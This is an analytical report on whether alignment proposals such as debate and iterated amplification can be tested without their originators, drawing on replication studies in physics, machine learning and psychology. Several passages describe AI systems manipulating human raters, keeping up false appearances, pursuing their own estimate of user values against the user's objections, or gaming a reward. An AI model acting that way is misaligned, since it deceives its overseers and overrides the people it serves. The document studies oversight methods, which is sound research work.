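# Whether Alignment Proposals Can Be Tested Without Their Authors

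## The question and the terms it needs

In April 2022, a group at New York University reported a test of debate, a proposed way of supervising advanced AI in which two systems argue for opposing answers and a human decides who wins. The human judges did no better with the arguments than without them. Someone then had to decide whether debate had failed or only the version the group tried.

Samuel Bowman (2022), in *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, wrote that he took his group's result as "a very slight update" towards thinking debate hard to use in practice. Paul Christiano, who had helped to invent debate four years earlier, replied in the comments that he strongly suspected longer exchanges, with several turns on each side, would work on the same questions. The two views hardly conflict, but Bowman was relying on papers that anyone can read, while Christiano also knew what he had meant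 by them.

Researchers who did not invent a proposal for making AI safe may be able to test it faithfully from what its inventors wrote down, or they may need the inventors' extra knowledge to avoid testing a misreading of it. If only the inventors can say which tests are fair, no experimental result counts against a proposal without their consent.

In this report, an originator is a person who conceived a proposal or co-wrote its first full statement. An outside tester is a researcher who tests a proposal they did not help conceive. Testers can be outside to different degrees, since one may know only the published papers and another may have talked with the originators for years.

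### What the proposals are for

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) defines AI alignment as the task of making AI systems reliably do what people want. An alignment proposal describes a way to train or supervise a system to do this, and gives reasons to expect the method to keep working as systems become more capable.

Such a proposal is awkward to test because its promise is about future systems. In 2019 Irving and Askell thought debate in natural language was well beyond any AI, and suggested that people play the debaters in the meantime. Language models have since removed that obstacle, but Irving and Askell also described one that remains. The originators want to use debate on questions that nobody can check by other means, yet an experimenter who has no other way to find the right answer cannot tell whether debate found it. So experimenters use a stand-in, a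 question whose answer they know and the judge does not. People can always dispute whether the stand-in was a good one.

Such methods are needed because much of the signal used to train AI systems comes from humans, who either show the system what to do or rate what it did. This works as long as a person can do the task or recognise when it has been done well. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives examples where people can do neither, such as making economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. For tasks like these, developers tend to use something they can measure instead, such as how satisfied users say they are. A system that pursues such a measure hard enough may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings.

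Scalable oversight means methods of supervising AI systems on work that an unaided human cannot judge reliably. Definitions vary slightly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes one from 2016, about making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight, and one from 2022, about supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the relevant skills. A method could help overseers who lack time without helping those who lack skill, or the reverse. Recent work mostly concerns the lack of skill. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses how to supervise systems more capable than their evaluator, and lists iterated amplification as one approach. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports finding no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production,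 so for now the evidence has to come from experiments and argument.

Iterated amplification, also called IDA, is Christiano's proposal to train an AI repeatedly on the output of a human helped by copies of the current AI. To find the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, for example, the human splits the question into smaller ones, gives those to copies of the AI and combines their answers. The AI then learns to give the team's answer on its own, and copies of the improved AI join the human in the next team. Christiano and colleagues assume that several copies coordinated by a human can outperform a single copy. If they can, the team always has something to teach the AI. The training is meant to teach the AI what people want as well as how to do it, because human judgment shapes every answer it learns from.

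Debate comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. Two AIs give their answers to a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Each AI tries only to win. In the authors' example one AI recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other Bali. The first objects that a passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge needed to know none of this beforehand. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues wrote that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical matter. They asked for experiments, in other words, and Irving and Askell later asked social scientists to help run them. (Multi-agent debate, in which several models discuss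 a question and then vote, is a different technique with a similar name.)

### Four reasons for needing the author

If a careful reader of these papers still has to ask Christiano or Irving what they meant, one familiar explanation is tacit knowledge of how to do or judge something. The sociologist Harry Collins used the idea to explain why physicists struggled to repeat one another's measurements. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), he defines tacit knowledge as things scientists can pass on through personal contact but which "cannot be, or have not been, set out" in words, formulae or diagrams.

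The "or" in that definition joins two situations that need separating, because more writing can resolve only one of them. A reader may need the author because the knowledge cannot be put into words, or because the author could have written it down but did not. Alignment proposals add two more situations. Collins's physicists were trying to copy an experiment that another laboratory said it had already made work, but an alignment proposal's author may not have decided what the method is, or may have decided and then changed position.

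When people call a skill tacit, they usually mean that it is hard to put into words. Collins mentions things that people can convey only by pointing or demonstrating, and abilities like speaking one's own language, which people use without knowing how. A feel for how to break a hard question into good pieces might be tacit in this way. Beth Barnes, who had run debates about a short story, described something similar in a comment on Bowman's post: human debaters often do not know why they think a passage implies something. A longer paper will not convey this kind of knowledge. The originator can convey it by working alongside the tester, watching the tester's attempts and correcting them, but the tester then becomes less of an outsider with every visit.

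Much of what readers lack is more ordinary than that. Journals are short of space, and people sometimes hold back the tricks of their trade. Collins also describes "mismatched salience", where the author does not realise that the reader needs to be told something and the reader does not know what to ask. Alex Zhu's experience with iterated amplification seems to be an example. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu (2018) reports having been "very confused" about Christiano's plans and having asked him for clarification many times. Christiano asked Zhu to correct serious errors in earlier drafts of the FAQ and accepted the final text as a reasonable account of his views. A good part of what Zhu had been missing could therefore be written down.

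The remedy in such a case is to explain further in writing, but the author needs a confused reader's questions to find the gap. Working alone, the author will probably expand on whatever already seemed important, which is how the gap arose.

Asking an author about a proposal cannot settle details that the author has not decided. Introducing a series of posts on iterated amplification in 2018, Christiano called it "a research program rather than a worked out solution". When a reader later asked, *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*, Christiano answered that the algorithm was "still not really fleshed out" and that its various versions were each unsatisfactory in some way. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, complained of "a lot of free variables" in what Christiano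 might have in mind. Each reply seemed to him to settle one difficulty while making others worse, and he could see no single setting of all the variables that would make the scheme work.

If a proposal leaves design decisions open, somebody has to fix a version to test. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei did so for their own experiments. They listed three design decisions (which tasks to train on, how to build the team, and how the AI learns from it), stated their choice for each, and noted that later work could choose otherwise. An outside tester can do the same without anybody's permission, though the result initially applies to that version. An undecided author should be asked before the experiment, because someone who decides after seeing the data may sincerely settle on a version that the data don't bear on.

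Authors also change their minds, as they should when they find problems. In the same reply, Christiano wrote that limits he saw in iterated amplification had led him to imitative generalization, a training method he regarded as closely continuous with it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a revised form of the debate game. Someone who read the 2018 papers correctly and built exactly what they describe might therefore be testing a method that its originator has partly moved on from. To avoid confusion, the tester can give the date of the version being tested, and the originator can keep a public record of what changed, when and why.

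These situations are harder to tell apart in a live argument than in theory, because an originator might say "that isn't what I meant" when reporting an old intention, making a decision on the spot, or retreating. Even a candid author can find it hard to tell which of these applies. Christiano recalled that he had discussed some of the limits of iterated amplification before 2018, but that it had not been clear whether they would require a fundamental change or only minor adjustments. Dated drafts and posts are better evidence of what an author intended than memory is.

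### Misreading a proposal and learning nothing from a test

The complaint that outside testers misread a proposal is easy to confuse with the complaint that their result therefore provides no evidence about it, but either can be true without the other.

The New York experiment shows that a test can be limited even when the researchers understand the proposal. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, knew that debate as proposed involves an exchange. They chose to start with one argument per side, and wrote that the study was not strong evidence against the broader usefulness of such a set-up. Researchers testing their own proposals also run tests with this kind of limit. Christiano and colleagues, who proposed iterated amplification, used a hand-written program in place of the human in their first trials,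 and stated plainly that the results did not address whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

A critic can misunderstand a researcher's views and still identify real problems. Yudkowsky warned that he might be criticising his own "potentially straw misunderstanding" of Christiano. In a reply printed with the essay, Christiano called the difficulties legitimate and said that he largely agreed with the account of them, though not with the account of his current beliefs. Similarly, an experiment based on a misreading can still be valid if the mistake doesn't affect the outcome. Some mistakes even strengthen a negative result. If the testers accidentally made the task easier for debate than its originators require, and debate failed anyway, the failure is stronger evidence against it.

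To check whether a tester misread a proposal, one can compare the tester's description of it with what the originators had already published. If several competent readers independently arrive at the same wrong version, the text is probably at fault. Another check is the ideological Turing test, which a reader passes by stating a view so well that its holder accepts the statement as their own. Yudkowsky was referring to this test when he said he did not claim to pass Christiano's "ITT". An originator's complaint after a bad result is weaker evidence than any of these, unless it matches something the originator wrote earlier.

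A fair test meets the conditions under which the proposal predicts success, so that failure counts against it. Many of those conditions are auxiliary assumptions, which are things outside the proposal that must hold before a result bears on it, such as the judge being competent. In 2019, Irving and Askell published a list of requirements for debate experiments, including that the debaters know more than the judge, and anyone can check a later experiment against it. If an experiment failed to meet a condition, it is even better to rerun it with that condition met. If the result stays the same, the original departure from the proposal made little difference, regardless of who interpreted the proposal correctly.

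It also helps if the originator says in advance what would count as evidence. Christiano partly did this in his reply to Bowman, where he wrote that it would be "a pretty significant update" about debate or about human reasoning if debates with several turns could not handle the reading questions. But he added that such debates might have to get pretty complicated, and he didn't say how many turns they would need. A tester who stopped at two turns, or at six, would still have had to ask him whether that was enough.

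## What other fields found when experiments were repeated without their authors

It is hard to say how much the New York group's result would have changed if Christiano had told them in advance how many turns a debate needs. Researchers in other fields have tried to find out how much the result of a repeated experiment depends on the original author's help, and their answers range from almost entirely to not at all.

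### The laser nobody built from the papers

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. He observed that people know more than they can tell. Cyclists, for example, stay upright by steering into each fall, and few of them could state the rule that relates how sharply they steer to their speed and angle. Learning that rule from a book doesn't teach anyone to ride. Polanyi thought scientists learn much of their trade the same way cyclists do, by practice, working beside someone experienced and picking up habits the teacher may never have noticed.

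Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, looked for tacit knowledge in physics laboratories. He held that all knowledge is partly tacit, even in abstract subjects. For example, a pupil who can solve equations knows that x means the same thing in chalk as in print, without ever having had a lesson on it. Collins chose to study experimenters because their know-how shows in whether their equipment works.

The equipment was a new kind of gas laser. Physicists wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power, but at high pressure electricity tends to arc through the gas instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, avoided this by sending very short pulses across the laser's axis, and announced its TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser in early 1970. The device was not large or especially expensive, at £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built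 the simplest version could build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. Nobody he interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting unpublished reports, although several had tried. Staff at every laboratory that succeeded had visited, telephoned or temporarily worked at one that already had a working laser. Collins traced twelve such transfers, and in four of them somebody moved between laboratories for a long period. Builders often went home after a visit, failed, and came back with more questions.

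The written instructions left out some details because nobody had thought to mention them. In Physics Today's interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives the example of a big, heavy capacitor. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand it on the bench, which would make the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited another laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. This detail can be written down in one sentence once someone has noticed it.

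Some physicists also withheld information because they feared that larger laboratories would take their ideas. They answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A member of Origin told Collins that what you publish proves you have done something, but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

Even the laboratories with working lasers did not fully understand them. One builder had four conflicting theories of how the device worked. For one model, the source laboratory handed out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found the job impossible, and Collins estimates that the attempt took perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. So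 an originator can be wrong about which conditions matter, even with a working device, and a tester who meets every condition on the originator's list may waste a lot of effort on some of them.

Collins offered the laser as an illustration and warned that these physicists were not typical of scientists. He also did not claim that every builder needed Origin. A British defence laboratory, which he calls Grimbledon, and a French one were at most six months behind Origin in building a more advanced version. Later articles improved, and one included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that used it began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances. Collins later studied Russian measurements on sapphire that Western physicists took about twenty years to repeat.

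### When hidden knowledge explains too much

In *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994), the philosopher Stephen Turner doubted that members of a community share hidden, tacit knowledge. Nobody can observe such knowledge passing between people. When two people perform alike, each may have formed their own habits through practice and correction. If Turner is right, visitors to a laser laboratory build their own skill from examples and correction, rather than receiving tacit knowledge from the people who work there.

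Collins later made a stronger claim than Turner would accept. As Taber (2013) explains in a review of his later book, Collins places an important part of tacit knowledge in society as a whole, with individuals drawing on it. One example is the craft knowledge that laboratories struggle to pass on. But the laser study's findings don't depend on that claim. People told Collins about two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser, and both failed. Visitors to a working laboratory got something that documents and well-informed middlemen did not provide. Turner's argument is about what they got, and it doesn't change the practical advice to visit.

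When a competent laboratory follows the instructions and nothing happens, the instructions may have left something out or the method may never have worked, and the failure looks the same in both cases. People usually assume the first and infer that tacit knowledge was missing. Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, finds a related tension in Collins's work. Collins treats tacit knowledge as something real that people have or lack, yet he also developed the idea of the experimenters' regress, in which scientists can judge an experiment only by its result and the result only by the experiment. This problem hardly arose with the laser, because Origin had a working one and anybody could see whether a copy worked too.

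### Writing to the authors of machine-learning papers

A published algorithm is closer to an alignment proposal than a laser is, because the paper should contain the whole method. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, checked how often it does. Between 2012 and 2017 he tried to implement the methods from 255 papers, writing the code himself. He dropped a paper if he saw the authors' code before he had succeeded. He also excluded papers by friends and colleagues, since knowing how someone communicates might give him an advantage. His main test of success was whether his code could confirm at least three quarters of a paper's claims. He reproduced 162 of the 255, or 64%.

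He wrote to authors about 50 of the papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers for which an author replied, and one of the 24 for which nobody replied.

The gap is very large, but Raff did not decide at random who would reply. Authors who answer email may also write clearer papers, or have more faith in their results. Raff suggests that a reply may also have motivated him to keep going. He scored each paper's readability by how many readings he needed before he felt he had implemented the whole method. He reproduced all 45 papers that took one reading but only 14 of the 75 that took six or more, though a helpful reply could have saved him several readings. His tables don't break down the replies by readability, so nobody can tell from them how much of the gap would remain among equally readable papers. To find out, someone would have to collect authors' replies and then hide a random half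 of them from the person writing the code.

More encouragingly for outside testers, Raff reproduced 139 of the 205 papers (68%) whose authors he did not contact. The 50 papers whose authors he did contact were probably harder to begin with, since he often wrote to clear up a gap in the paper. He listed the reasons attempts had failed as unclear notation, missing steps, derivatives left for readers to work out, and small settings that turned out to matter. An author could have fixed any of these in writing. The least readable papers were on average three to six pages shorter than the others, which suggests that some authors had run out of room. These results come from one programmer's attempts, and Raff warns that someone with a different background might struggle with different papers.

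### Psychologists who took advice first

In 2015 the Reproducibility Project: Psychology reported its attempts to repeat 100 published studies. In 11 cases, the original authors had raised concerns about the design beforehand that the new team did not resolve. Only one of those 11 attempts succeeded. Critics thought the unresolved concerns were a likely reason for the failures. The originator of an alignment proposal makes much the same complaint when they say an outside tester left out something important.

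*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) tested the complaint by repeating ten of the 11 studies, each in two versions. One version kept the design that the original authors had objected to. For the other, the team revised the design to meet the objections, then sent it to expert reviewers, in many cases the original authors, who could ask for further changes before anyone collected data. A total of 13,955 people took part at 59 sites.

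The reviewers' changes made almost no difference. The team measured each effect as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The median was .37 in the original studies, .04 with the criticised designs and .05 with the revised ones. The revised designs raised the correlation by an average of .002 or .014, depending on the method of analysis, and the margins of error allow an average improvement of about .05 at most. Two of the ten revised designs produced a statistically significant effect, while none of the criticised designs did, but both effects were a third of their original size or less.

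One of those two studies, which might show what a good revision looks like, tested whether people become more willing to make peace after a conflict once their psychological needs have been met. The criticised version used a story about an employee who takes two weeks off for a honeymoon. The team replaced it with one that students could relate to more easily, about someone whose roommate tells them to move out, and tried it on students first. The correlation rose from .02 to .09, compared with .27 in the original study. In another study, on racial attitudes, the experts' version moved the result the wrong way, from .05 to −.16. With ten studies, chance could easily produce one such rise and one such fall.

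But the teams whose designs were criticised had used original materials where they could get them and had asked the original authors for comments. Many Labs 5 therefore measured what formal expert review adds when competent people have already made a serious effort. It doesn't show how well someone would do with only the published paper.

*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019), an earlier project in the same series, set out to answer that question. Twenty-one American laboratories repeated a 1994 study in which Americans who had thought about their own death showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one. Psychologists call this a mortality salience effect. The team chose it because it had strong support and people thought that reproducing it required unwritten know-how. They randomly assigned about half the laboratories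 to work out their own procedure from the published methods, without asking experts. The other half followed a procedure that the team had developed in long exchanges with several of the original authors.

Neither group found the effect, so the project could not show whether the advice helped. Klein and his co-authors called this "the worst possible outcome". For the final version, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022) kept 1,550 participants from 17 laboratories and estimated the effect at 0.07 standard deviations, with a margin of error that includes zero.

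The original authors' involvement did not end the argument either. Tom Pyszczynski, who had co-written the 1994 study, objected with two colleagues that the team had departed from its published plan, which they read as requiring at least 40 participants per condition in each laboratory. When they left out the smaller samples, they found the effect. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, then analysed the data under 45 combinations of inclusion rules. Only two gave evidence for the effect, and that evidence was weak. The objectors' analyses covered only the laboratories that had taken advice from the original authors. The strictest also required participants to be white, born in the United States and strongly attached to American culture. The original authors had proposed those requirements before the replication failed, because they thought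 the effect might appear only in such people. But the requirements left 225 people out of more than 2,200, too few to settle whether the effect exists.

Still, some psychologists think an author's advance agreement makes a failure much more informative. Lakens (2022) argues in *Collaborative Author Involved Replication Studies* that original authors who have approved a design as the best test they know of cannot blame it afterwards. In one of his examples, researchers repeated a study of whether people respond faster when their movement matches the direction described in a sentence. Before collecting data, they and the original authors agreed that an effect of less than 50 milliseconds would be inconsistent with the theory. The replication had more than 1,200 participants, compared with at most 72 in each original experiment, and found an effect close to zero.

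Lakens also counts Many Labs 4 as a study of this kind. That seems generous, because giving advice on a test is a much weaker commitment than agreeing beforehand what result would count against you. Klein and colleagues say that the original authors' advice did not amount to endorsement, and that at least one of those authors said they would not have run the study in the months around the 2016 presidential election.

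### Why the answers differ

A repeated experiment succeeds only if the original result is real and the new experiment is good enough to show it. An author can help only with the new experiment. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an author's advice raises the chance of running a good enough experiment from 40% to 80%. If a hundred teams each repeat a real result, the advice raises the expected number of successes from 40 to 80. If only half the results are real, it raises the number from 20 to 40. If none are real, every team fails with or without the advice, so counting successes can't show whether the advice was good.

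The TEA laser certainly worked, and Raff rarely suspected that a paper's results were false, so in both cases the original authors' help could make a repeat succeed. Psychologists can't assume that a published finding is true. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to repeat findings from 164 papers, of which about half succeeded. The ten studies in Many Labs 5 were probably less reliable than average, because nearly all of them had already failed to replicate once. Ebersole and colleagues write that if the original findings were false positives, their project did not test what expertise can do.

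The death study does not necessarily disprove the theory behind it, either. Twenty-two laboratories with 3,447 participants successfully repeated a different experiment based on the same theory (Rife, 2025, *Registered Replication Report*).

People copying a device can also keep adjusting their work until it succeeds, which people testing a claim can't safely do. A physicist can adjust a laser until light comes out. Raff could debug his code until his numbers matched the published ones, and he once spent four and a half years doing so, on and off. A psychologist who kept adjusting an experiment until the effect appeared would eventually get one by luck.

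### Where alignment proposals fit

Some of the work in testing debate or iterated amplification resembles Raff's. A tester has to choose training settings, write instructions for the judges and get the software running, and someone who has done it before can point out a setting that people often get wrong. Other parts, such as splitting a question into useful pieces, may be more like building a laser.

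The central claims of the proposals are closer to the claims in psychology. If lies in some setting are not easier to refute than to tell, no advice from Irving and colleagues will change that. Christiano told the New York group that longer exchanges would probably work. He may have identified a problem like the misplaced capacitor, or he may have been like the reviewers in Many Labs 5, who asked for sensible improvements to experiments that then failed anyway. Nobody could tell which from the advice alone.

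A tester who follows such advice also has to decide whether they are building or testing. Someone who changes the rules of debate until the judges improve may have found the right set-up, as the laser builders did, or may have stopped at one that worked by chance. Laser builders could check by switching the machine on again the next day, but a debate experimenter needs new questions and new judges.

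Deciding what counts as the same experiment requires some theory. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* gives the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as its stimulus. Researchers repeating it today could use Obama again or the current president, depending on what they think the original claim was about. Someone testing a 2018 debate proposal has a similar choice about which AI models should debate.

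The strongest reason to involve originators would be that they know how to make the method work, but the comparison with the laser is weakest there. Origin's staff could show visitors a working laser. The originators of debate and iterated amplification have run small-scale trials, but they cannot show anyone a system that reliably supervises an AI on questions nobody can otherwise check. They can usefully tell a tester what they meant, but on making the method work at full scale they are more like the middlemen in Collins's study, who had all the particulars and had never built a laser.

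Grimbledon may be a better model for outside testers. By 1971 it was the most advanced British laboratory working on the TEA laser, and most of the others turned to it for help, even though it had not invented the laser. An outside group that got a debate experiment to work and could show others how would be in much the same position, even if it had not proposed debate.

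## Iterated amplification: what is written down and what is left to the reader

A laboratory that hoped to become the Grimbledon of iterated amplification would start from the published procedure, whose core fits on one line:

A(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, A(n)))

H is the human overseer, and A(n) is the AI after n rounds of training. Amplify forms the team of human and AI copies, and Distill trains the next AI on the team's answers. The reader has to fill in much of what both steps involve. In *Iterated Amplification*, the collected series of his posts, Christiano presents the scheme as "a general outline into which we can substitute arbitrary algorithms".

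### One round of training

In the version that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei built in 2018, Amplify starts with a question. The human thinks of a subquestion that would help, and a copy of A(n) answers it. They repeat this a fixed number of times, and then the human answers the original question. Amplify outputs the question paired with that answer. Distill uses many such pairs to train a new model, A(n+1), to predict the answer from the question alone, without a human or subquestions.

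Iterated amplification can start with an AI that is no help to the human. In the 2018 version, the first AI, A(0), answers at random, so the human can answer only questions that need no help. The AI learns those easy answers, which lets the human answer slightly harder questions in the next round. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the work, describes starting instead with people demonstrating small tasks for the AI to copy.

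In *Capability amplification* (2016), Christiano shows how a team can know more than its members. Someone asks whether table salt or sugar dissolves better in water, and the AI doesn't know. The human asks it how people measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar (2 kilograms). The human can then combine these answers, which the AI had not done, and conclude that sugar is about six times more soluble.

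A small gain in each round can be enough. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one copy, the next model still has something to learn from them. The copies can also work one after another, which helps with tasks that a human team could not usefully divide up.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, learned in a similar loop. It searched ahead from its first guesses to find better moves, then trained itself to guess those moves without searching. But the rules of Go determine who has won, which provides an outside check. Iterated amplification has no such check, so the only standard for a good answer is the way the human splits questions and combines the replies.

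### A worked example

Suppose a town has only one-way streets. They run from the station to the market and to the school, from the market to the park, from the park and the school to the bridge, and from the bridge to the hospital. The question is how many streets someone must walk along to get from the station to the hospital. The human has no map, but can look up which streets leave any one place.

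The human uses the same method for every starting place. If a street leads straight to the hospital, the answer is 1. Otherwise the human asks the AI how far the hospital is from each neighbouring place, takes the smallest number and adds 1. If the AI can't give any of these distances, the human answers "don't know".

| Round | What the team can newly answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Bridge: 1, from looking up its streets |
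| 2 | Park: 2, and school: 2, because the AI now knows about the bridge |
| 3 | Market: 3, because the AI now knows about the park. Station: 3, because it knows about the school |

After the third round of training, the AI answers "3" for the station without consulting anybody, and no human ever looked at more than one place's streets at a time.

Christiano and colleagues used a harder version, with 64 places and 128 one-way connections. Their procedure could ask only for a random neighbour of a place, or whether a particular connection existed, so it could not list a place's neighbours. It therefore also asked the AI for the best first step from x to y, found a second candidate, and compared the two. The appendix says to compare their distances from z, but z is one of the candidates, so z must be a slip for y, and the procedure keeps whichever candidate is closer to the destination. Anyone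 who programs the procedure can catch this because the correct distances are easy to compute, but a slip in instructions for splitting up a question about economic policy could go unnoticed for a long time.

### HCH, the theoretical limit

Suppose Distill copies the team perfectly and A(0) never answers anything. A(1) then answers as a human working alone would, and A(2) answers as a human would with the help of several copies of A(1). If each person asks two subquestions, A(n) does the work of 2ⁿ − 1 people, or three people after two rounds and 1,048,575 after twenty.

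Continuing this process without end gives HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an idealised tree in which a human can ask questions of copies of themselves, who can ask further copies, and so on. Nobody could run HCH, but in *Capability amplification*, Christiano argues that, under some simple assumptions, repeated amplification converges to something very similar.

This lets testers find the scheme's limits without training an AI. If no arrangement of people passing questions to one another could do a task, amplification cannot do it either. Christiano's own hard case is writing a very good textbook on general relativity using people who have never learned calculus and who each work for a single day. Probably none of them could learn the theory in that time, so they would have to write correct sentences about something none of them understands. Christiano wrote that this "sounds like a hard problem",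 and researchers have since tried splitting up easier problems among human volunteers.

### Why the AI should stay aligned

The argument for safety works like a proof by induction. If A(n) is trying to help the human, then a human assisted by several copies of it should form a team that is also trying to help. The team is more capable than A(n+1), the model it is training, so it should be able to recognise bad behaviour. A(n+1) should then learn to help too, and the same argument applies to the next model.

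Amplification can break this chain even when every member of the team means well. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines a team that first asks what the user wants, then asks which action is best according to those values. Though each question seems harmless, the team is now pursuing its own estimate of the user's values, and it may continue even if the user objects. Christiano thought the people splitting questions would need to understand which kinds of optimisation to avoid, and he was counting on theoretical progress that researchers had not yet made.

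Distillation can break it as well. The new model learns from a sample of questions, so it may match the team on all of those and still behave differently on a rare question outside the sample. Mistakes also carry over from round to round. In the 2018 experiment, the model was always less accurate than the team it was copying, and the team did slightly worse on each level of difficulty than the model did on the level below. This hardly matters for counting streets, but if the model loses some of its willingness to help, the next team will include copies of that worse model.

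### What the 2018 experiment tested

Shortest paths were one of five computing tasks. In another, the AI saw a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to say where a given item would be after many shuffles. The team could ask where the item would be after half as many shuffles, then ask the same question again starting from that position. The other three tasks were following a chain of variable definitions, summing a function over every input that fits a pattern, and finding the label of a group of connected points.

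The researchers used a hand-written program in place of the human and trained a second model to predict that program's decisions, which was then part of most of the teams. With a real human, the researchers would also train a model to predict the person's decisions, because human time is expensive.

The experiments compared iterated amplification with ordinary training on correct answers. Amplification did about as well, though it took modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification used no correct answers to the full questions, but it called the program that splits questions between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the task.

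The loop could easily have failed because the AI learns from a team of copies of itself. Its target changes as it learns, so early mistakes could have spread to everything it learned later. The experiment is good evidence that this need not happen when someone supplies a correct way to split the questions.

The paper's experiments did not test most of the safety argument. They could not test the hope that the AI will pick up people's values along with the task, because counting steps through a graph involves no value judgement, such as how to weigh the cost of a transport system against its reliability. The paper also reports no search for rare inputs that might make the models misbehave. OpenAI had put off using real humans to avoid complications, and the researchers wrote that removing such simplifications would ultimately test whether the method is useful for complex real-world tasks.

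### What a tester still has to choose

Chi Nguyen wrote in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) that people not working directly on the scheme were often confused about it, and that no existing account was both easy to follow and complete. An outside tester who has read everything will still have to make several decisions.

The first thing the texts leave open is who splits the questions. In the 2018 paper it is a human, later a model that imitates the human, and eventually perhaps the AI itself. *Universality and security amplification* adds the possibility of an explicit "core" of reasoning, which researchers would write out and understand in advance. Christiano thought that if amplification works well, it is about equally likely to use such a core or a messier one learned from humans. A tester could therefore reasonably recruit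 volunteers to split the questions or write rules for splitting them.

The texts conflict on how much each worker sees. Some describe an ordinary person who can read a long message and think about it for hours. William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), calls this high-bandwidth oversight. In low-bandwidth oversight, a worker sees only very small pieces of text.

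Christiano wants small pieces for security. A clever argument might persuade a worker to sabotage the team, and if the workers are all copies of one person, it will probably persuade the others too. He proposes to break messages down until they are too simple to contain such an attack. He felt fairly safe if 10⁸ different messages could reach a worker, and fairly unsafe at numbers like 10³⁰. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸ possible two-word phrases, and phrases of seven or eight words reach 10³⁰. People can also check the smaller set. Ten people who each invented a message every thirty seconds would produce about two million a year, and Christiano thought that by concentrating on likely attacks they could be as effective as a much larger random search.

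Workers who see so little lose some human abilities. If nobody sees a whole French sentence, translations will get worse, and after enough rounds the system may know no French and only suggest using a dictionary. Christiano was willing to accept this if the system could still learn to make good use of outside information, including from human experts.

Saunders thought Christiano considered low-bandwidth oversight the version most likely to work. But in the 2018 paper, published six months later, a human looks at small parts of a long document as needed and evaluates whole aspects of a transport plan. In the comments on Saunders's post, one reader had to ask which version Christiano's main method for splitting questions assumed, and learned that it suits low-bandwidth oversight best but could work with either. A commenter asked Christiano for a worked example of the method and found his reply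 less complete than they had hoped.

This conflict matters less for negative results than for positive ones. Saunders argues that if high-bandwidth oversight fails, low-bandwidth oversight will fail too, since its workers have less information. So if volunteers fail even with whole pages and plenty of time, that is evidence against both versions. If they succeed, the low-bandwidth version remains untested.

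The tree in HCH has unlimited depth, and each round of training adds a level, but the texts don't specify when to stop. They also don't specify how long each worker gets. *Capability amplification* alone mentions twenty seconds, eight hours and a day in different illustrations. Christiano later came to think that the capability of the trained models limits how large a tree they can stand in for.

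In the texts, the AI can learn either by imitation or from a reward. The 2018 experiment used imitation, but in the same paper Christiano and colleagues suspected that for many important applications they would have the team define a reward and train the AI to maximise it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an August 2019 interview, Christiano said he normally imagined distillation this way. The choice affects safety because a model that maximises a reward may find answers that please the team for the wrong reasons, whereas an imitator has less incentive to look for them. A tester who copied the originators' only published experiment would be testing the version that Christiano less often had in mind.

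The one-line formula omits two further choices, although Christiano thought that good average behaviour would not be enough for safety. One is whether the overseers inspect the model's reasoning. They may need to, because the trained model can solve a problem in a completely different way from the team that taught it. Christiano told AI Impacts that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, might reveal that the model was relying on something it shouldn't. The texts do not specify what overseers should inspect, or when. In *My understanding of how IDA works*, a reader who had worked out how the scheme gains ability was still confused about where transparency and similar safeguards fit in.

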